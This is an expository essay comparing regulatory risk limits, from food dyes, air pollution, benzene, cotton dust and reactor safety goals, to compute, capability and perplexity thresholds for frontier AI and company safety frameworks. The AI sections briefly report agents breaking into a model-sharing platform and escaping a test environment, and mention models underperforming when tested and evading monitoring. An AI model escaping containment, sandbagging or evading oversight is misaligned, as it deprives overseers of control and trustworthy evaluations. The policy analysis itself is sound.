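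By the 1980s scientists could estimate very small risks, and the FDA relied on such estimates when it tried to approve two cosmetic dyes that caused cancer in laboratory animals. It put a user's lifetime risk of cancer at no more than 1 in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and 1 in 9 million for Red No. 19. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit agreed that these risks were trivial. By comparison, eating one peanut with the permitted level of a natural mould toxin every 250 days carries a risk of 1 in a million. But the court ruled "with some reluctance" that Congress had left no exception for trivial risks. It also recognized that the ban could make people less safe, since a manufacturer might replace a dye that had a 1 in 20 million risk of cancer with one that had a 1 in 10 million risk of some other toxic effect.

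A risk that is trivial for one person can still cause many cancers across a population. If all 340 million Americans used Red No. 19, the estimated risk could mean about 38 cancers over their lifetimes, or one every two years. At $10 million each, the loss would be about $5 million a year, so even a regulator who balanced costs and benefits would have had to weigh the dye's benefits against that loss. For Orange No. 17, the same calculation gives a 1 in 56 chance of a single cancer in the whole country.

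The clause also covered pesticide residues in processed food, while a different law let the EPA weigh benefits against risks for raw produce. In 1992 a court ordered the EPA to apply the clause literally, and in 1996 Congress removed pesticides from it. The new test for all food is "a reasonable certainty of no harm", which regulators usually take to mean a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in a million. In a few cases, such as a threat to the food supply, benefits can justify a higher risk, but never more than twice the usual lifetime limit.

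The clause still applies to additives and colourings, and in January 2025 the FDA used it to ban Red No. 3 from food and swallowed medicines. In its Federal Register order (2025), the agency states that the dye meets the ordinary safety standard. Male rats given large amounts develop thyroid tumours, but through a hormonal route that matters little in people. The highest human exposure was 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, while rats given 35.8 showed no such effect. (The FDA calls this a 210-fold margin, though the two figures imply about 143.) The FDA still had to ban the dye because the clause covers cancer in any animal.

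Yet the FDA had already concluded in 1990 that Red No. 3 caused cancer in rats. It ended the dye's use in cosmetics that year but allowed it in food for another 35 years, until it acted on a petition from consumer groups. Food companies may use it until January 15, 2027. Congress had also made an exception in 1977, when it blocked a ban on the sweetener saccharin that many dieters and diabetics opposed. The rule allowed no exceptions, but the FDA and Congress made at least these two, and neither had to justify its decision by comparing costs and benefits.

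### Safe levels in air

The Clean Air Act of 1970 requires the EPA to limit common pollutants to the level "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety", and to review each limit every five years. Industry groups argued that the agency had to consider costs, partly because closing factories makes workers poorer and so less healthy. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc* (2001). Justice Antonin Scalia accepted that poverty harms health, but found that Congress had dealt with the problem elsewhere in the Act by letting the EPA waive deadlines for essential plants.

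Scientists know of no safe level for ozone or fine particles. Any limit above zero leaves some people ill, so the EPA can't set one from the health evidence alone. In 1997 it set the ozone limit at 0.08 parts per million instead of 0.07, explaining that the effects at lower levels were less certain, that none of its scientific advisers had backed a stricter limit, and that 0.07 was closer to the natural background. These are sensible reasons for stopping somewhere above zero, but they don't show that 0.08 is safe.

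Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed with the result in *Whitman*, tried to explain how an agency could set a limit above zero without considering costs. He argued that what counts as safe depends on what people ordinarily tolerate. They call football equipment safe at a level of risk they would never accept in drinking water. The EPA may also ignore trivial risks, he added, and a limit that sent society back to the Stone Age wouldn't protect anyone's health. His argument is persuasive, but ordinary tolerance already reflects cost, since people accept more danger in football than in water largely because they enjoy football and clean water is cheap.

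Regulators can also consider costs openly once the limit is set. States may consider them when deciding what each polluter must do, companies can ask for exemptions, and the EPA can extend deadlines by years. Los Angeles has repeatedly missed ozone deadlines and still exceeds the limit.

Breyer's best argument for ignoring costs at the start is that nobody knows what future technology will cost. In 1970 Congress required carmakers to cut certain pollutants by 90%, and one senator warned that this could force the industry out of existence. Carmakers fitted catalytic converters and stayed in business. A regulator who had relied on the 1970 cost estimates might well have settled for a smaller cut.

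The EPA lowered the ozone limit to 0.070 parts per million in 2015, and in February 2024 it lowered the annual limit for fine particles from 12 micrograms per cubic meter to 9. In November 2025, under a new administration, the agency asked a court to strike down the 2024 limit.

### What cleaner air was worth

The usual evidence for limits set without regard to cost is a 2011 EPA study. The agency estimated that in 2020 the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act would prevent 230,000 early deaths and bring benefits of about $2 trillion, at a cost of about $65 billion. Even a tenth of those benefits would be about three times the cost.

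But the study covers the whole programme, much of which does consider costs, including vehicle standards and the trading of permits for the pollution that causes acid rain. Its total can also hide individual limits that were too strict. Presidents have long required the EPA to analyse the costs of its air limits, even though it may not use the results to set them, so figures exist for some individual limits. In 1997 the EPA estimated that meeting the new limit for fine particles everywhere would cost $37 billion a year and bring benefits of $20 billion to $110 billion. Meeting the new ozone limit would cost $9.6 billion and bring benefits of $1.5 billion to $8.5 billion. On these estimates, the fine-particle limit probably passed a cost-benefit test and the ozone limit failed, though both were set under the same law, without regard to cost.

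*Clean Air*, an article in the economics institute publication Resources, describes the refusal to count costs as an "appealing, and expensive, faith". The record suggests that this refusal was much less expensive than industry feared. The record doesn't show that a regulator who weighed costs would have done worse, though that regulator would have had to defend each limit through years of argument about costs that nobody could yet know.

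### Significant risk in workplaces

American law on toxic materials at work requires the limit that best protects employees "to the extent feasible". In the 1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) assumed that no dose of a carcinogen was safe unless industry could prove otherwise, and always set the lowest limit industry could meet. In 1978 it cut the limit for benzene, a solvent that causes leukaemia at high doses, from 10 parts per million of air to 1. OSHA's research arm had first proposed 1 part per million for a different chemical, because that was about the lowest level simple instruments could detect. It then proposed the same limit for benzene, partly because city air already contained up to half that much.

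In 1980 the US Supreme Court struck the limit down. The leading opinion held that OSHA first had to show that the existing level more likely than not posed a significant risk. According to the opinion, a 1 in a billion chance of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't significant, but a 1 in 1,000 chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. These risks differ by a factor of a million, and the opinion left OSHA to decide where between them a risk becomes significant.

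OSHA might have met this test with its opponents' figures. An industry witness had testified that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is a risk of about 1 in 2,000, half the level that the justices thought a reasonable person might act on. OSHA had refused to rely on any such estimate because it thought precise numbers were impossible. It then calculated the risk and, in 1987, reissued the limit of 1 part per million, which still applies. It estimated that exposure over a working life would kill 95 in 1,000 workers at the old limit, compared with 10 at the new one. Two public health researchers, William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan, later estimated that the nine-year delay would cause between 30 and 490 deaths from leukaemia.

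So requiring a number can do harm even when the number supports the rule. Legal Planet's *Climate Change Versus the Benzene Case* (2009) adds that nothing in the statute required quantification, and that judges who ask for it where the science is weak force an agency to choose between doing nothing and pretending to be more certain than it is. An agency that had to show a significant risk from a frontier AI model would face the same choice, with far less data than OSHA had on benzene.

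### Feasibility and its critics

Once a risk is significant, OSHA must reduce it as far as is feasible. Cotton mill owners argued in 1981 that the benefits of a limit should also be in reasonable proportion to its costs. The US Supreme Court disagreed. It held that "feasible" means "capable of being done", and that Congress had already decided how to weigh costs against benefits by putting workers' health above all other considerations except those that would make protecting it unachievable.

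The case concerned dust that causes byssinosis, or brown lung, which had disabled about 1 in 12 current and retired mill workers. OSHA set limits of 200 micrograms per cubic metre for making yarn, 750 for weaving and 500 for most other work, at an estimated total cost of $656.5 million. The industry wanted 500 for yarn, which would have left about 25% of those workers with at least mild disease, compared with about 13% under OSHA's limit. A union asked for 100, but OSHA found that mills lacked the technology to meet it. OSHA set the loosest limit for weaving because dust controls there might not have worked however much the mills spent.

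A feasibility standard can leave one worker in eight ill, while the Delaney Clause bans a dye with a cancer risk of 1 in 19 billion. Results in the cotton mills were better than predicted. Mills bought newer machines that produced less dust and more yarn, yearly compliance costs were roughly a third of the forecast, and the disease became rare. The original limits remain in force.

The law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner made the main case against the standard in *Against Feasibility Analysis* (2010). They point out that it depends on what an industry can afford, which has little to do with how much good a rule does. As a rough guide, OSHA has treated a rule as feasible if it costs an industry less than 1% of its revenue or 10% of its profits. By that guide, a rule that saves one life for $90 million is feasible in an industry with $1 billion of profit. A rule that saves ten lives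 for $5 million may not be feasible in an industry with thin margins and $20 million of profit, because it would take a quarter of that profit, even though the first rule costs 180 times as much per life. Masur and Posner accept that closing factories hurts workers, but think an analyst should count that harm with the other costs instead of treating it as a barrier.

David Driesen, also a law professor, replied in *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation* (2011) that lost jobs fall heavily on a few people, while a small price rise is spread across all customers. He argues that it is therefore fair to demand every reduction in risk short of widespread closures. Congress reserves the standard for serious harms, which makes absurdly expensive rules less likely than Masur and Posner suggest. Regulators can also often find out what equipment exists and what it costs, even when nobody can credibly value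 the benefits.

Driesen's last point is the strongest, and it explains why the feasibility standard gave a clear answer in the hypothetical release decision when the experts disagreed about the danger. But the objection about poor industries still applies. Courts ask whether an industry as a whole can bear a rule, and will accept the failure of a few weak firms. That test works for an industry of hundreds of cotton mills, but in an industry with a handful of leading companies, any company losing money could claim that an expensive safeguard threatened the whole industry, however dangerous its model.

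### Safety goals for American reactors

Nuclear regulators had to set limits for accidents that had hardly ever happened. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of the public but doesn't define it, and until 1975 nobody had a method for calculating a reactor's overall risk. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, advisers to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drew up trial limits, which the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes.

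The advisers based many of their numbers on comparisons. They estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. For the same output, they proposed that a reactor should cause at most 10 delayed deaths from cancer, and aim for fewer than two. They gave extra weight to large accidents by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so that 1,000 deaths at once counted as about 4,000. They also included a cost test from the beginning, under which a plant below the limits would still have to make any improvement that cost less than $1 million per delayed cancer death averted, or $5 million per early death averted.

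The goals that the NRC adopted in 1986 are simpler. For people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents, or about 1 in 2 million a year. Their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of their cancer risk from all other causes, or about 1 in 500,000 a year. Many in the industry had wanted 1%. No calculation shows that 0.1% is right, but it keeps the risk from a reactor very small compared with the dangers people already face. The goals were still NRC policy in August 2025, although President Trump had ordered the commission that May to rewrite its regulations.

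The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals have never been binding. The commission says they are not a regulation, but that they shaped its guidelines on when to make existing plants install new safety equipment. It can demand adequate protection at any cost, but must normally show that anything beyond that is worth the money. The commission largely uses its own judgement to decide what counts as adequate.

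A risk of 1 in 2 million a year at a single plant is too small to observe, so engineers calculate it by estimating how often each part will fail and combining the results. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a critic of the industry, gives a reason to doubt these calculations. Two plants in Tennessee, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, have the same design and owner. According to the first calculations, an accident was 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah, but some recalculation reduced this to only twice as likely.

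Engineers can at least compare part of the calculation with experience. The NRC also aims for no more than one case of severe core damage in 10,000 years of reactor operation. In the about 15,000 reactor-years up to 2011, five reactors suffered such damage, or one every 3,000 reactor-years. One of the five was a Soviet design that the NRC would never have licensed, but the record is still a good reason not to trust the calculated figures too far.

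The goals also leave out some of the worst effects of an accident. Radiation from Fukushima killed nobody promptly, so the disaster would barely count against the goal for prompt deaths, even though it emptied whole towns. The 1980 advisers discussed the loss of farmland and water supplies but could not find a good basis for a limit.

### Tolerable risk in Britain

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also began with nuclear power, after a public inquiry into a new reactor recommended that it explain which risks people should have to tolerate. In the resulting document, HSE acknowledged that many experts thought risk figures were too uncertain, and too difficult for most people to understand. It published them anyway because it believed the public was entitled to an accurate account.

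In 2001 HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the approach to all industries. It sorts risks into three bands, which Brightmine's *R2P2* summarises as unacceptable, tolerable and negligible. A yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. Below 1 in a million, HSE usually asks for nothing more. Between these limits, how much more a company must do depends on the test of gross disproportion.

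A limit on each individual's risk can miss the danger of one large accident, so HSE also said that an industrial site should have no more than a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. The figure comes from studies of Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where thousands of people lived beside oil and gas works and the authorities had judged the remaining risk just about tolerable. The limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers similarly matched the risk in the most dangerous ordinary jobs. Both limits therefore reflect what governments and employers had already allowed, which is weaker evidence of what people would agree to than asking them.

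HSE didn't design its limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for disasters on the scale people fear from AI. At that rate, accidents that each kill 50 people cause an average of one death every hundred years. To allow the same average for accidents that each kill 10 million, the limit would have to be 1 in a billion a year. The invented release decision borrowed HSE's figure, so its limit was about 200,000 times looser than that. Even the stricter figure gives no extra weight to many people dying at once. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* says inspectors should allow for "large numbers of people being killed in one go" when they decide whether a precaution costs too much. Britain's nuclear regulator also has a separate target for accidents that kill 100 or more people, and expects new plants to keep the risk of one below 1 in 100,000 a year.

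### When a limit works

The limits on air pollution and cotton dust worked best, and in both cases inspectors could measure what the law limited. A company that disputes a reading can take its own. No instrument can measure a reactor's risk, so the NRC relies far more on rules about equipment, staff and procedures, which inspectors can check, than on its safety goals.

The regulators of air and cotton dust also knew roughly how much harm each dose did. OSHA had data showing that byssinosis rose steadily with dust levels, so it could say what a limit of 200 micrograms would achieve that a limit of 500 would not. Without that knowledge, an exact limit can be pointless, as it was for Red No. 3.

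Both problems also recurred, with thousands of mill workers falling ill each year and smog in cities every summer. Regulators could therefore see from the data when a limit was in the wrong place and move it, so the first version could be crude, as the benzene limit of 1 part per million was. A limit meant to prevent a disaster that happens only once has to be right the first time, because regulators can't wait for the harm and then adjust it.

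Finally, these limits needed someone to enforce them. States that fail to plan for clean air can lose federal highway money, and citizens can sue the EPA if it misses a deadline. Red No. 3 stayed in food for 35 years despite one of the strictest rules in American law, because nobody forced the FDA to apply the rule until the petition.

A limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe would fail the tests of measurement, known effects and repeated experience, and an enforcer could not make up for that. A regulator would do better to limit something it can observe, such as how often skilled testers get past a model's safeguards, though it would still have to guess how much a given failure rate adds to the risk of catastrophe.

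## Risk and capability limits for frontier AI

Lawmakers and AI companies have tried to limit three features of a frontier model: how much computation its training takes, what it can do, and how much harm it is likely to cause. Computation is the easiest of the three to measure but the least closely related to disaster.

| Type of limit | What it measures | What usually follows when a model exceeds it | What still lies between the limit and harm |
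|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Arithmetic operations in training | The developer must report, test and plan | Whether the model can do anything dangerous, and everything in the next row |
| Capability | What the model can do in tests | The developer must add safeguards or stop | Whether anyone tries to misuse the ability, gets past the safeguards and succeeds |
| Risk | Probability and size of the harm | The developer must reduce the risk or withhold the model | Only errors in the estimate |

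Legislators chose to count the arithmetic operations used in training as a proxy for risk because a company can estimate the number before training starts, and because larger training runs had reliably produced more capable models. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws were relying on this pattern just as companies were turning to other ways of improving models, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

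The pattern has weakened a good deal since then. California's main AI law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He also says that relying on this threshold alone left the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. A commenter under backslashN's Shortform (2026) pointed out that because McCandlish said only "most", the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

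Since June, Anthropic has recommended a computation threshold of 10²⁵, even though it expects the change to affect its own models more than most rivals'. This tenfold cut would help for a while, but if better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, they would offset the cut in about two years.

### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed combining risk limits with capability thresholds in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A risk limit might require that an AI system raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by no more than a given number of percentage points. Such a limit directly specifies how much danger society will accept, whereas a capability threshold alone gives no reason to stop at one ability rather than a slightly weaker one. But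 risk estimates are unreliable, so the paper recommends that companies set a risk limit, use it to help decide where the capability thresholds belong, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think regulators should ultimately set the risk limits.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* attempts the middle step, the translation from risk into capability. Its basic quantity is expected harm. For each route that an attacker might take, the expected harm in a year is:

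number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

An attack succeeds only if every stage succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of each stage's chance of success, given that the earlier stages have worked. If intruders have two ways in, such as tricking an employee or exploiting a software flaw, the chance of getting in is one minus the chance that both fail. The harm due to AI is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, summed over all routes. An exposure factor then adjusts this total for the type of release. The factor is 1 for a model that the public uses through the company's servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for published weights, because anyone can remove the model's safeguards.

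In an invented example, criminals make 10,000 ransomware attempts a year. Tricking an employee works 20% of the time and exploiting a flaw works 10% of the time, so they get in 28% of the time. Half of those who get in spread through the network, and half of those do serious damage, so 7% of attempts succeed. At $1 million of harm each, the expected harm is $700 million a year. A new model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the chance of spreading through the network to 70%. Expected harm rises to $1.47 billion a year, of which $770 million is due to the model.

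| Release | Assumed exposure factor | Added harm a year | Within a limit of $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted customers only | 0.2 | $154 million | Yes |
| Public, on the company's servers | 1 | $770 million | Yes |
| Published weights | 3 | $2.31 billion | No |

A regulator can also start from the risk limit and work out how capable a model must be to reach it. With 15,000 attempts, a public release reaches the limit when the model gives attackers an 81% chance of spreading through a network. Testers could check for this capability threshold on a practice network like the one the paper relies on, where a full attack takes 32 steps. But testing can't show how many new criminals the model would draw in, and if they raised the number of attempts to 20,000, the threshold would fall to 61%, which this model exceeds.

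The paper acknowledges this weakness and presents its inputs as illustrative. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The width of that range is more than a thousand times the $770 million in the example, so nobody could tell from worldwide totals whether the limit had held. For biological weapons, the researchers found too little evidence to propose any number.

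Expected harm is also the same for 770 ordinary ransomware attacks as for a 1 in 1,000 chance of a single $770 billion disaster. A limit on expected harm is therefore a hard constraint that gives catastrophes no special weight. A regulator who wanted to give them more weight would need a separate limit for large accidents, like the one Britain uses for industrial sites.

For AI that does AI research, the paper proposes limiting the pace of progress rather than expected harm. An auditor would measure the trend in AI progress and check whether a new model breaks it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic already describe this danger in terms that fit such a limit. Its weakness is that steady progress towards dangerous abilities would never trigger it.

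### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. The death and damage thresholds are roughly consistent, since 50 deaths come to $710 million at the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per life.

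However, SB 53 doesn't forbid a developer to release a model that poses such a risk, and it sets no maximum probability. The developer must publish a framework that explains its own thresholds and safeguards, must follow that framework, and must report serious incidents. The state can fine the developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework. A company that promises to stop at a certain capability therefore takes on a legal duty that a vaguer rival avoids, which gives companies a reason to promise little. Companies may also rewrite their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

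New York's legislature went further in the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which prohibited releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. From January 2027, it will require large developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, but it will not make any level of danger illegal.

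The European Union comes closer to a hard constraint. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk. A 2025 code of practice describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it must decide in advance what would make each risk acceptable. They do this with measurable tiers, which they define mainly by capability, and they must leave a safety margin. They may go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must act, for instance by restricting or withdrawing it.

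A European regulator can require a company to set a stopping point, but the company chooses where. Signing the code of practice is voluntary, and Meta refused. The AI Act's duties still bind companies that don't sign, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million in California.

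### What companies have promised

Most of these frameworks began as voluntary promises. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading developers agreed to name the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites a count by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, in which 9 of 12 published policies contained conditions for halting deployment and 8 contained conditions for halting development.

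How firm these conditions are depends on when a company may set them aside. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI would halt further development if a model reached the "Critical" level, until it had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, as long as it announces the change and stays more careful than the rival. Google DeepMind says that its measures will protect society only if other developers provide similar protection. Meta's 2025 framework calls for development to stop at the highest level of risk, but below that level Meta weighs benefits as well as remaining risk. These documents mix hard constraints, balancing and comparison with competitors, sometimes for the same decision.

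The companies' thresholds are also hard to compare. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks describes what a model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's threshold is based on the extra harm a model would cause, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google's. Anthropic put off setting a cyber threshold, then dropped the category in February 2026, a few months before its Mythos models became known for their hacking ability. It still tests its models for this danger, but no test result automatically requires a safeguard.

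Independent reviewers have given AI companies low marks for risk management. In 2025, SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored 12 frameworks against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the results ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have reached only 52%. Almost none of the frameworks stated in numbers how much risk the company would tolerate. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, gave no company better than a C+ overall or better than a D for its plans to control superintelligence. These grades mostly measure what companies have written down. A company could score well and still ignore its policy, but it can't be held to a limit it hasn't written down.

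### How Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic used to have one of the clearest rules for when to stop. It promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, to pause training whenever its safety measures were inadequate for its models' abilities, regardless of what its competitors were doing.

Version 3.0, published in February 2026, ended that promise. Anthropic now separates the steps it will take on its own from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and it moved some of the most demanding safeguards to the industry's list. In exchange, it promised a public roadmap for safety work and regular risk reports, some with outside review. It would now delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

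Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else of the danger. The company had hoped governments would follow with rules of their own, but they had not. And without outside help, no company could achieve security strong enough to protect against thieves working for a hostile state. Anthropic's underlying view was that safety is "a collective action problem". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that the company wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while competitors raced ahead.

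Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, welcomed the additional reporting but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually with no single moment that set off an alarm. He also took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models.

Whether Anthropic was right depends largely on what rivals would do during a pause. Suppose four developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 3.9%, and it falls to 3.0% if one careful developer stops. But if the other three each become a third more dangerous as a result, perhaps because they lose its safety research or feel less pressure to match its standards, the pause no longer reduces the total risk. If they each become 50% more dangerous, the pause increases it. Nobody has measured this effect, and a company that wants to keep going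 has an incentive to believe it is large.

Anthropic's reasoning is an expected-value argument for giving up a hard constraint. It may be correct, but a company that reserves the right to redo the calculation each time no longer has a fixed limit. The calculation doesn't rule out every pause by a single company. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a test environment. It describes the competitive disadvantage of stopping as real, but the company evidently survived a short pause.

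### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

By October 2026, people in the industry were openly discussing a cap on how intelligent models may become. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, described the idea as a new part of the debate about slowing AI down. The next month, OpenAI proposed a way to measure such a cap.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model gives a probability of 1/2 to the word that comes next and 1/8 to the word after that, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were guessing among four equally likely words. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Stanciuc reported in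 *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026) that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models have losses below 0.8.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, built on this idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient.

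Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control over the future. Taken literally, this is a hard constraint. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be impossible to control if it were vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

But the proposal leaves out most of what would make it binding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That description is fair for now, because a limit without a number can't stop anything. The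 idea that limits should move is easier to defend, since the EPA has lowered its ozone limit several times and each version was binding while it was in effect.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's loss figures and welcoming shared measures, but objecting to a limit based on loss alone. Loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, where developers reward it for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026), so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3.

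OpenAI's figures support this objection. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart with nearly the same score, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes. So a limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed most of what OpenAI achieved until late 2025. Scores have improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so a limit would restrict companies more now, at least until they found another way to improve.

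Kaplan expects companies to look for a way around the limit. If a rule restricts only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement-learning environments contributed to recent incidents. A developer could also make a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker.

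*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of such cheating. Perplexity becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to something that then appears, so a brilliant model that gave the letter Z zero probability would have the worst possible score. An auditor would notice that, but might miss a subtler trick. Larsen and colleagues are more concerned that researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, so progress could catch up very fast once somebody lifted or broke it. They would therefore also restrict improvements in training methods. Even so, they support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party enforces it, because it would give people more time and companies could amend it later.

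Kaplan would add measurements of a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Narayanan, who doubts that forecasters can estimate extinction risk, thinks the last of these is a better target for regulation than compute, superintelligence or thresholds of harm. Specifically, Narayanan would regulate a closed loop in which AI improves itself without people.

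### Which limits a regulator could use

Regulators who set the limits on air pollution and cotton dust could measure the hazards, knew their effects and had repeated experience to draw on. No limit on frontier AI has all three of these advantages.

A company can count the computing operations it uses in training almost exactly, but developers usually keep the total secret, and McCandlish acknowledges that publishing it puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. Perplexity is also a definite number, though it depends on the text that testers choose and on how a model divides text into pieces. To compare scores, developers would need a shared set of hidden test documents, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble fairly easily. Capability tests are less exact, and a model may perform below its ability when it detects that it is being tested. A risk estimate depends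 on all of these measurements and on guesses about what criminals would do.

The measures rank in the opposite order by how much is known about their connection to harm. An estimate of expected harm, however rough, is directly about harm. A test in which a model takes over a practice network provides some evidence about real attacks. But nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity, so a limit of 0.75, say, would be a guess about what models past it could do. The same is true of a limit on computation, so both are more useful for deciding which models need close inspection than which are too dangerous to release.

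Cyberattacks are frequent, so if companies reported them reliably, a regulator could learn whether they rose after a model's release and adjust the capability threshold accordingly. For biological weapons, where a mistake could be far worse, there may be no such record until after a disaster. It is probably best to set that threshold well below the level that experts fear, and to raise it only on strong evidence that the safeguards work. The regulator should acknowledge that this would rule out some harmless uses.

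Enforcement is a separate and more tractable problem. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic announced plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key figures. People with that access could check a count of operations, a perplexity score or the result of a capability test. But they would be there at Anthropic's invitation, and their job would be to report. To enforce a binding limit, a regulator would need a legal right to the same access at every developer and the power to stop a model.

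## Rights against being put at risk, and outright prohibitions

Every limit discussed so far allows some risk, and a regulator who permits it is deciding for people who never agreed to it. On a rights-based view, those people have a claim that other people's gains can't outweigh. A regulator who took that claim literally would prohibit the activity instead of weighing its costs and benefits. Legislators have tried prohibitions on threats to endangered species, on some uses of AI and, in a 2026 bill, on superintelligence.

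### The argument from rights

The rights argument against frontier AI has three premises:

1. People have a claim that others not expose them to a serious chance of grave harm without their consent.
2. Gains to other people do not cancel that claim.
3. Companies that develop frontier AI expose everyone to such a chance, and hardly anyone has consented.

If all three are true, a developer wrongs people by exposing them to the danger, even if no disaster follows. Likewise, someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger wrongs the stranger even if the chamber is empty.

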